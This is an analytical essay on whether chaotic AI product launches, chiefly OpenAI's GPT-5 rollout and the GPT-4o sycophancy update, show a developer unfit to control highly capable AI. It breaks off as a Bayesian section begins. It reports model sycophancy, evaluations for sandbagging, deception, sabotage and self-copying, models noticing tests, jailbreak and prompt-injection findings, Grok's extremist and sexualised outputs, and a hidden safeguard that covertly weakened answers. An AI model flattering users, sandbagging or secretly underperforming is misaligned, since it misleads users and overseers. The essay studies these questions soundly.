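# Does a botched product launch show that a company is unfit to control highly capable AI?

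## What is the argument, and what happened at the GPT-5 launch?

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released a new AI model, GPT-5, on 7 August 2025. Parts of the release broke, users revolted over other parts, and the company reversed several of its decisions within days. On 21 August Said Kaymakci, a career coach and organisational consultant who had built his own working routines around ChatGPT, drew a large conclusion from the episode in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* (2025). If a company could not manage a product launch "without chaos and backtracking", he asked, how could anyone trust it with the most powerful technology ever made? (This was an opinion article, and the publisher added a note that it did not necessarily share the opinion.)

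The technology he had in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, quoted this definition alongside a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the term is not very useful. The question of trust is about highly capable systems, meaning those that can do most skilled intellectual work and could cause severe harm if their developer lost control of them. A company is fit to run such a system if it has the competence, honesty and organisation that a dangerous activity demands.

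Kaymakci makes a track-record argument, using a company's past behavior to predict how it will behave in a new and more serious situation. People often reason this way about surgeons and borrowers, and the same argument would apply to any AI developer that has had a bad launch.

### The argument

The article presents a dilemma. The first possibility is that progress in AI has stalled, as Kaymakci thought GPT-5 showed, and that Altman had therefore sold investors a future he could not deliver. Altman had promoted the model as a "PhD-level expert" in everyone's pocket and as another step towards AGI. If Altman knew he could not keep such promises, Kaymakci argued, they came close to securities fraud, on a scale that could hurt the whole economy. Kaymakci counted $364 billion a year in capital spending by the large technology companies and almost $300 billion of venture capital since 2023, all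 based on expectations about AI.

Kaymakci is more alarmed by the possibility that progress has not stalled and OpenAI really is on its way to AGI, because a company that launches in chaos would then soon control something far more dangerous than a chatbot.

Later evidence has weakened the first half of the dilemma. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests of AI models into a single Capabilities Index, put GPT-5 at 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. Even in August 2025, the public product was a doubtful guide to the state of the art. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* that Altman told reporters OpenAI had better models but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. Later progress does not prove that every promise to investors was honest, but it shows that the stall on which the charge depended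 did not happen, so the argument now depends on the second half of the dilemma.

Written out as premises, with the unstated steps filled in, it goes something like this:

1. OpenAI launched GPT-5 chaotically and had to reverse itself.
2. The chaos came from governance failures, meaning failures in how a company decides, checks, escalates or discloses, as distinct from faults in the product itself.
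3. A company that fails in these ways with a consumer product will probably fail in the same ways with a highly capable system.
4. With a highly capable system, such failures could be catastrophic, and the company could not repair them by bringing back the previous version.
5. Nobody should leave a company in sole control of a dangerous technology if it will probably fail in ways that could be catastrophic.
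6. So nobody should leave OpenAI in sole control of a highly capable system.

Kaymakci states premises 1, 2 and 4 more or less outright. He assumes premise 3 without arguing for it when he writes that, had GPT-5 been AGI, "those same governance failures could have been catastrophic", since "same" implies that the failures would also have happened with AGI. Premise 4 is his best point. OpenAI recovered in August 2025 by switching an old model back on, and a remedy like that might not exist for a system that resists its developer's control. But OpenAI's defenders can also use this premise in reply, because a company may reasonably take less care over a step it can undo.

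Readers have drawn at least three different conclusions from all this, and they need very different amounts of support. The most modest is that the launch is some evidence of unfitness. For that, it is enough that launches like this one happen more often at unfit companies than at fit ones. A bolder reader concludes that the launch proves OpenAI unfit, which would require that no fit company, or almost none, could have had such a week. The third conclusion is that AI developers need outside oversight, and this one might stand even if the launch were worthless as evidence. Kaymakci himself supports it with considerations that have nothing to do with GPT-5, such as the estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, of a 10% to 20% chance that AGI wipes out humanity. (His proposals range from independent audits to a federal safety board.)

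Others raised a similar worry without mentioning any chaos. The day after the launch, Albergotti (2025), in *Why AI can't be trusted for mission-critical work yet*, highlighted a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It said that OpenAI was closer to building superintelligence than to "figuring out how to control" it. Albergotti agreed that nobody can control today's models with anything near certainty. The merit of that complaint does not depend on how smoothly the GPT-5 launch went.

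### The launch, day by day

A launch failure is a release in which an AI product visibly breaks, misbehaves or harms users, or the company has to reverse course. The GPT-5 launch qualifies at least because the product broke and OpenAI had to reverse course. Several quite different things went wrong, and whether the launch also supports premise 2 depends on what they were.

The launch began with a livestream on Thursday 7 August, in which OpenAI presented GPT-5 with bar charts of test results. Some of the bars did not match their labels, as FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) describes. In one chart, the bar for 69.1% was no taller than the bar for 30.8%, and the bar for 52.8% was taller than both. In another, on deception, the bar for 50.0 was shorter than the bar for 47.4.

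The second error, the 50.0 on the slide, was probably a wrong label on a bar that was correctly drawn as the shorter one. On the same day, OpenAI published its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests of the kind developers usually publish at release. It gives the rate of deception in coding tasks as 0.17 for GPT-5's reasoning model and 0.47 for its predecessor, o3. The label therefore made the new model look worse than OpenAI's own data did. This is evidence against an attempt to mislead, although Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for ‘Mega Chart Screwup’ from GPT-5 Launch* interpreted the chart as flattering the model.

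According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT as Sam Altman admits bumpy GPT-5*, Altman blamed tired staff and human error in the last hours before the broadcast, and pointed out that the blog post and the system card had the right figures. Strictly speaking, this was a governance failure, since somebody should have checked the slides against the card, but it was a very minor one.

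Removing the older models did far more damage. OpenAI announced in its release notes for 7 August that it would retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and others when GPT-5 arrived. Business and education customers kept the old models for 60 days, but everyone else lost them as soon as GPT-5 reached their account. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced the notice in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) and found that losing GPT-4o, until then the default for most users, was the biggest single complaint on ChatGPT's Reddit forum. In VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that replacing many models with one meant users would not have to pick.

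The loss disrupted some users' work routines and was personal for others. One Reddit user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, in a post that received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

OpenAI made a product decision and carried it out as planned. Nothing malfunctioned, but the decision rested on a mistaken assumption about its users. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, OpenAI executives told reporters at a dinner a week later that they had expected just about everyone to welcome an upgrade and had not considered the attachment some people felt to particular models.

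The launch still raises a governance issue. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later promised consumers a schedule for model retirements. He remarked that OpenAI already gave its enterprise customers that kind of predictability (Windows Central, *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*). The company therefore had a procedure for retiring models in an orderly way but did not apply it to the largest group of people affected. This is the best support for premise 2 from that week's events.

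The third problem, also on 7 August, was a plain technical fault. GPT-5 is a set of models. Paying users had previously chosen models from a menu, which Altman called a "very confusing mess". GPT-5 instead uses a router, which selects a model for each request. It sends most questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying. According to OpenAI, the router bases its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it calls for, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this". The company keeps training the router on signals that include how often users switch models by hand.

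On launch day the router broke. In a post the next day, which Willison (2025) copied in full, Altman admitted that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for "a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. Many users could not switch to a familiar model because the old menu was gone, so an ordinary outage looked to them like a bad model. In the same post Altman announced changes to the router's "decision boundary", the line between questions for the fast model and questions for the reasoning model. This suggests that OpenAI also thought the router could choose better even when it was working.

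Routing is hard to get right. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois whom Goldman interviewed, compared it to building a recommendation system as good as Amazon's, which takes many specialists and several years. A company that knew this could have kept the menu for a few weeks while it watched the router at full load. Removing the menu was another product decision, and it made the technical fault worse.

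The broken router gave people weaker answers than OpenAI intended, which is seldom dangerous in a chatbot. Later in 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that routes emotionally sensitive conversations to a reasoning model that handles them with more care, as Turley explained in a notice that Willison (2025) republished. Giving a router that job makes an outage like the one on 7 August riskier, because it could leave a distressed user with the wrong model.

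The launch also came with usage limits. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the standard paid plan, could send 100 messages every three hours before ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, and could put 200 questions a week directly to the reasoning model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). Setting these limits was a product decision made with limited hardware. Traffic through the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models, roughly doubled within a day of the launch, and Altman warned of a severe capacity shortage the following week. OpenAI may have planned poorly for demand, but a rationing rule that annoys subscribers is weak evidence of how a company would handle danger.

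OpenAI began to back down on Friday 8 August. In his post and in a question session on Reddit, Altman promised to double the Plus limits, show users which model was answering, make the reasoning mode easier to select and let Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o. He said the start had been "a little more bumpy than we hoped for". By Saturday GPT-5 had reached all free users and the main paid plans, and The Decoder reported that OpenAI admitted misjudging demand and was making GPT-4o available again. (Platformer dates the return of GPT-4o to Sunday.) Over the weekend OpenAI raised the allowance for reasoning messages to 3,000 a week for paying users, fifteen times the original figure. *Sam Altman Addresses GPT-5 Rollout Issues, Brings Back GPT-4o for Users* reports that OpenAI also brought back a menu the following week, with "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes and optional access to older models.

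The quick reversal counts partly in OpenAI's favour, because the company noticed the trouble, admitted it and acted within about a day. But few people remarked at the time that OpenAI, under pressure from its customers, had brought back a model it had itself measured as worse on a point of user safety. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to flatter users and agree with whatever they say, after withdrawing a version of GPT-4o for that fault earlier in the year. On the company's own test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model scored 0.052. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and by 75% among paying ones.

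According to an excerpt from The Verge in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*, Altman made that decision himself. He maintained that "way under" 1% of users have unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. But the product had 700 million weekly users, and even 0.1% of them is 700,000 people. For sceptics of OpenAI's governance, this decision deserves more attention than the charts.

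Turley and Altman admitted mistakes in the second week. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025) reports that by 13 August Turley had called it "a miss" not to keep GPT-4o available at least for a while, and had promised notice before future removals. At the dinner on Thursday 14 August, Altman said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," in the version that Roytburg took from The Verge; Platformer's reporter heard "definitely screwed some things up". Altman said the company had learned what it means to upgrade a product for hundreds of millions of people in a single day. He also defended the launch, saying that ChatGPT was reaching a new high of users every day and that many of them liked the automatic switching.

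The admission covered only "some things", which is less than the headlines suggested, and the record supports that narrower reading. Premise 1 is true, but premise 2 is only partly true. The router fault was technical, the limits were due to capacity, and the charts were a checking error with no lasting effect. The treatment of GPT-4o does show a real weakness in how OpenAI made decisions, because the company withdrew the model without the notice it gave to businesses and then restored it despite its own figures on sycophancy. But that weakness is less serious than the "deep governance problem at the heart of OpenAI" that Kaymakci saw in the same events.

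### The safety work for the same release

Kaymakci does not discuss OpenAI's safety work for this launch, which bears more directly on whether the company could control dangerous AI. That work follows OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. Under its framework, OpenAI tested GPT-5 in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve AI. OpenAI may release a model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

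A model reaches the High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning model could do this, but judged that it was close and treated it as High. It said this was mainly to prepare the organisation for more capable updates.

Because of the rating, OpenAI runs a fast classifier on all traffic to the reasoning models to check whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a second, slower model determines which category of biological threat it belongs to, if any, and whether the user may see it. OpenAI can ban people who keep probing, and in extreme cases may report them to the police.

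Outside testers checked some of this. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a version of the model that OpenAI had trained to answer everything, and found it broadly similar in capability to the equivalent version of o3. The version with safeguards refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer and more realistic tests. In all, more than 400 external testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours trying to make GPT-5 misbehave.

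OpenAI also published unfavorable results. GPT-5's fast model was statistically significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and one class of sexual content, although staff who reviewed the sexual material judged it low in severity. It was also worse at following the system's instructions when users tried to override them. Two outside groups that attacked ChatGPT with prompt injections, which are malicious instructions planted in web pages or e-mails that the model reads, reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI fixed some before release and left others for later. During launch week, VentureBeat reported that the security firm SPLX had found GPT-5 still open to such attacks unless users added their own protection. Of that week's complaints, this one came closest to a safety problem, but it received little of the attention that went to GPT-4o.

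The most important assessment for the track-record argument came from METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. METR had three weeks with the reasoning model before its release and examined three ways a developer might lose control: the model might speed up AI research more than tenfold, deceive its developers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or survive and copy itself outside their control. METR tentatively judged all three unlikely, even allowing for some further development.

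One basis for this was METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate for GPT-5 was about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1.5 hours for o3, though the uncertainty range ran from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. The estimate fit the long-term trend, which was already a reason to doubt that progress had plateaued. METR also used an automated monitor to check the model's reasoning in 789 test runs for signs that it was underperforming on purpose, and found no clear evidence of it. People who read some of the reasoning did find that the model sometimes realised it was being tested, and in one case correctly named the test.

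In the same week that OpenAI published incorrect bar charts, it had a written procedure for dangerous capabilities, had applied a stricter rating than its evidence required, and had let outsiders examine the model before release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) called the evaluation "a big step forward" in assessing the risk of catastrophic loss of control. A company can evidently be careless in one area and careful in another, which is a problem for premise 3.

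But the reassurance depends heavily on what OpenAI told METR. METR could not verify how OpenAI had trained the model, so it sent the company a checklist of questions, such as whether any training had pushed the model to hide its reasoning, and relied on the answers. It took no rigorous precautions against a model that was trying to fake its results, because it thought current models were very unlikely to do so undetected. METR is also not fully independent of OpenAI. In its report on a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR disclosed that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. And GPT-5 turned out to be far from the dangers in question, so it was an easy case for the procedure.

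METR also noted that if it had found serious risks of the three kinds, the best time to act would already have passed when it received the model, because those risks arise as soon as a company uses a model internally or a thief copies it. METR wanted such assessments to happen before or during training, or with enough margin to cover the next stage of development. The most important decisions about a highly capable system would therefore come well before a public launch, at a stage customers never see, so the launch offers only indirect evidence of how a company makes them.

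## Which launch failures say something about safety?

Companies make these decisions in private, but a failed launch sometimes brings part of one into the open. The company publishes an explanation, employees talk to reporters, and outsiders can compare the two. What they learn about safety depends less on how bad the product looked than on what people inside the company knew and how they acted on it. Five questions help to sort the cases:

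1. Did anyone raise a warning before the release?
2. If so, who overruled it, and why?
3. Did the company skip a safeguard that it had said it would apply?
4. How long did it take to correct the fault?
5. Did the company give a full and accurate account afterwards?

All five are about governance. A company running a highly capable system will also be under pressure to ship when its staff give vague warnings about a system whose tests look fine. How the company handled such a warning about a chatbot resembles that situation much more than a router outage does. The list leaves out harm to users. Harm matters for its own sake, but whether a launch hurts anyone depends on luck as well as on how careful the company is.

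The test is biased against frank companies, because outsiders learn of internal warnings mainly through leaks and admissions. If no warning has become public, the entry should be "unknown" rather than "none". Candour should count in a company's favour even when the company admits something bad.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered users. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, and a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

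The problem arose during reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover different aims, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often reward agreement, so the new signal pushed the model towards agreeing. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

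The update then went through OpenAI's usual review. Offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects like maths, coding and personality, generally looked good. The A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update, also looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested for harm by malicious users.

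None of these checks measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, included a rule against it. Such a test was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022.

In the remaining check, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk to the model. Some of them reported that it "felt" slightly off. Their impressions conflicted with the numbers, and OpenAI launched the model because trial users had liked it. OpenAI later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

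Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. According to OpenAI, sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. But the employees who spoke to the New York Times said that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had found the update too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, and had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the team never put its concern into the formal test results. The employees were speaking months later, and hindsight may have made the concern seem more definite, but if the Slack channel existed, OpenAI's account made the warning sound vaguer than it was.

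Neither account identifies who approved the release. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former chief technologists and science advisers at US federal agencies, listed this among its open questions. The motive is easier to establish, because the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team, and the update succeeded on it.

OpenAI corrected the worst of it quickly. It started the release on a Thursday and could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

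The version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also too sycophantic. It was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had publicly criticised for this. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding, so milder sycophancy lasted until GPT-5 became the default in August. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update was live for only a few days, so it probably had no part in most of these cases. OpenAI also had an earlier warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it.

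OpenAI became more candid within a week. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", but did not mention the uneasy testers, the missing test or the decision to launch anyway. It also described thumbs ratings as part of OpenAI's general method for training its models, whereas the account of 2 May presented them as an additional signal in this update. In that second account, OpenAI was unusually frank for a company explaining its own mistake. Without it, the public probably wouldn't have learned until November that anyone had objected.

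### What the critics made of it

Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that OpenAI had not run the right tests and so did not know that its model was disobeying its goals. He wrote that OpenAI should have had a test for sycophancy, but that this was "only part of the story". He also wondered what such a test would have shown, and whether preventing AI misbehaviour might be much harder than today's world can manage.

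In Goldman (2025), *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Adler says that training a model not to flatter may instead teach it not to flatter "when it'll be obvious". Training can reward only what the developer can detect, so a model that flatters subtly may score as well as an honest one and pass the same tests. OpenAI had written down how it wanted its model to behave, but the trained model behaved differently. If Adler is right, this could have happened to a better-run company too. That weakens the episode as evidence against OpenAI in particular and gives more reason to worry about every developer.

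Later research supports the view that the fault is common across companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Stanford researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek and found them highly sycophantic. On average, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, was harsher about the company. He thought the launch decision showed a process close to a "five alarm fire", because OpenAI had no test for one of the most likely faults and then ignored the staff who noticed it. In his view the company tests for particular dangers and not for worrying behaviour in general. He wanted expert testers to be able to block a launch if they collectively felt that something was off, until somebody convinced them otherwise. He also complained that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs ratings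 as a reward. It had said only that it would revise its use of feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Even so, he praised the company for publishing as much as it did. Willison (2025) agreed that OpenAI's biggest mistake seemed to be trusting the numbers over the testers.

Releasing the update despite testers' unease, the mistake Mowshowitz and Willison point to, is better evidence of unfitness than the lack of a particular test. Every developer will lack a test for something, and an experienced person's unease may well be the first sign of an unfamiliar danger. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. If they feel uneasy about nearly all of them, going ahead in April was an ordinary judgment that turned out badly.

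### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

On 2 May OpenAI committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process, giving hands-on testing more weight, and improving its evaluations. In "some cases" it would let volunteers try a model in an early "alpha" phase. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

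The GPT-5 system card shows that OpenAI kept its promise about sycophancy tests. The nonprofit Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford judged GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

OpenAI's record on communication is mixed. It published GPT-5's known weaknesses at launch, as it had promised to do for updates. But although it had said three months earlier that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch", it gave ordinary users no advance notice that it would remove the models they were used to.

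Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI keeps its most important promise, which is to let qualitative warnings block a release. At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. OpenAI promised an alpha phase only in "some cases", which could mean very few, so that promise is hard to break. Georgetown Law later questioned the independence of the mental health professionals OpenAI says it works with, and whether they can change the company's behavior when their advice conflicts with making money.

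A fair test of the promise to block launches would need another case in which the metrics looked good but testers disliked the model, and no such case is public. The pressure that drove the April decision soon returned, however. In October 2025 Turley announced a "Code Orange" to staff, citing the greatest competitive pressure OpenAI had ever seen, and said that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Setting that goal broke no promise, but it shows that growth in use was still a target when staff next had to weigh it against caution.

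### Grok's posts and images

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on his social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update that had reactivated old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The instructions had made the bot echo extremist posts on X for about 16 hours.

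No internal warning has come to light, but xAI had already had a public one. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI said that someone had changed its instructions without authorisation. The company promised that employees would no longer be able to make such changes without review, and that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In July, another change to Grok's instructions produced worse output. Either the new review approved the change or the change bypassed it, and xAI did not say which in its apology. Either way, a safeguard that xAI had announced did not work, which makes the July episode more serious than its brief duration suggests. xAI deserves some credit for explaining the technical cause in detail.

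The sexualised images are a worse case on nearly every question. In late December 2025, after X made it easy to edit any posted picture with Grok, users began asking the bot to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

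Months earlier, consumer and child-safety groups had warned xAI that its image tool, released in August 2025 with a "spicy" setting, would lead to a flood of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes. xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but the product let users make them at scale.

X was slow to correct an obvious harm. On 9 January 2026 it restricted the public image function to paying subscribers, which reduced the volume of abuse but still let subscribers produce it. It did not announce a block on editing real people into revealing clothing until 14 January, and Reuters reporters testing Grok some weeks later could still obtain such images. Musk reacted to early examples with laughing emojis. In an automatic reply to press enquiries, xAI accused the "legacy media" of lying. Regulators in several countries opened investigations. xAI hardly needed an expert tester's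 intuition here, because the warning was specific and public and anyone could check it in a minute.

### Missing documents and a hurried week of tests

Some evidence about safety comes from launches that went smoothly for customers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April without a system card. Georgetown Law lists the GPT-4.1 release among several moves that worried safety experts that spring, along with OpenAI's release of its Deep Research tool before the tool's safety report.

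In its defense, Google said that the release was "experimental" and that it had tested the model. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, meaning one that advances the state of the art, so it would not get a separate card. In 2023, both companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models more powerful than existing ones. OpenAI's excuse fits the wording of that promise fairly well. Google's is weaker, because its model led the field and the public could use it, whatever Google called the release.

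When a document is late, outsiders can't tell, at the time when it matters most, whether the company tested carefully. The delay doesn't show that the tests themselves were late or bad. These two cases are modest evidence about safety. Each company delayed or limited a disclosure when it was inconvenient, but nobody has shown that either ignored a warning about danger.

The original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 raises a more serious question, although the product worked and users liked it. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure, meant to prevent catastrophic harm, to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The team compressed the tests into one week. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began, and one employee told the Post that the company had basically failed at the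 process.

OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the paper that staff had not skimped on them but had agreed afterwards not to work that way again. GPT-4o did not turn out to have catastrophic capabilities, so the rush did no known harm. Employees complained that the company had fixed the launch date before testing began, and a test that starts that late can hardly stop the release. The resolve to work differently may not have lasted, since Georgetown Law cites an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially reduced the time and resources it devoted to safety testing.

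Nothing visibly went wrong, so this was not a launch failure by the usual definition. But it is stronger evidence about OpenAI's fitness than the broken router of August 2025, because it concerns the procedure meant to catch catastrophic risks.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a small group of trusted cybersecurity partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Three days after the release, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. Whether this was a far bigger failure than the GPT-5 launch depends on who made that decision.

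The US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, so Anthropic is not the only source for the order's existence.

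The reason for the order is less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* said that the letter gave no specific details, but that officials seemed to be worried about a jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller explanation at the end of June, saying that researchers at Amazon had found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

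Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and older model. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic said it had deliberately set its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, to refuse many harmless requests as a safety margin. It said the Amazon technique got past the filters only within this margin and did not unlock the model's dangerous abilities. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also wrongly flags more ordinary coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

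Anthropic is not known to have ignored any warning before the launch. It had said publicly that some jailbreaks were likely, and it reports that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards beforehand. The suspension is therefore very weak evidence about the company's fitness. But nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, including the report that government testers agreed its safeguards were very strong. Its first statement also left out the exploit code, although the company had by then reviewed what it believed to be the report behind the order.

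Anthropic did make a mistake of its own in the same launch. When users asked Fable 5 for help developing frontier AI models, a safeguard could weaken its answers without their knowledge. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, which openly sent users to a less powerful model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and defended it as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. After an outcry, it agreed to make the safeguard visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

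Willison recorded the reversal on 11 June, two days after the launch, and thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals altogether. Anthropic had disclosed the practice in the system card, which counts in its favour, but few users read those documents. A model that secretly underperforms can also mislead outside researchers trying to measure what it can do. The practice was a deliberate decision about honesty, so it is more relevant to Anthropic's fitness than the much larger disruption that followed.

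### The cases compared

The last column gives a judgment of how much evidence each case provides about a company's fitness to handle dangerous AI, not how much harm the case caused.

| Case | Warning, and who overruled it | Stated safeguard skipped? | Time to correct | Candour afterwards | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Safety staff objected to the rush; leaders had set the date | Tests ran, but in one week | No correction before launch | Admitted stress, denied cutting corners | Strong |
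| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Unknown | Model card came late | About three weeks | Called the release "experimental" | Modest |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Unknown | No system card; OpenAI said none was due | Not applicable | Open about the decision | Weak to modest |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers uneasy; OpenAI preferred favourable user trials | Rule against flattery had no test | Days for the worst; months for the milder form | Thin at first, then frank but incomplete | Strong |
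| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Similar fault in May; no internal warning known | Promised review failed or did not happen | About 16 hours | Detailed on the cause, silent on the review | Moderate to strong |
| GPT-5 launch, August 2025 | Unknown | Ordinary users got no notice of model removals; dangerous-capability tests went ahead | About a day for most complaints | Admitted "some things" went wrong | Weak, except for the handling of GPT-4o |
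| Grok's sexualised images, from December 2025 | Outside groups warned months earlier; xAI went ahead | Product allowed what the usage policy banned | About three weeks, and then only partly | Poor | Strong |
| Fable 5's hidden safeguard, June 2026 | Unknown | No; the safeguard itself was the fault | Two days | In the system card but hidden in use; later an apology | Moderate |
| Fable 5's suspension, June 2026 | None known to have gone unheeded | None known | 19 days, under government order | Detailed, but mostly Anthropic's own account | Weak; not shown to be a company failure |

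## How much should one failed launch change our estimate?

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a belief in light of new evidence, lets us calculate how much a failed launch should change our estimate of the probability that a developer is unfit to run a highly capable system. Nobody has measured how many AI developers are unfit, or how often unfit ones botch their launches, so every probability in the examples below is illustrative. The examples show how much each assumption affects the result.

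### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds. A probability of 50% is the same as odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. In this form the rule is one multiplication:

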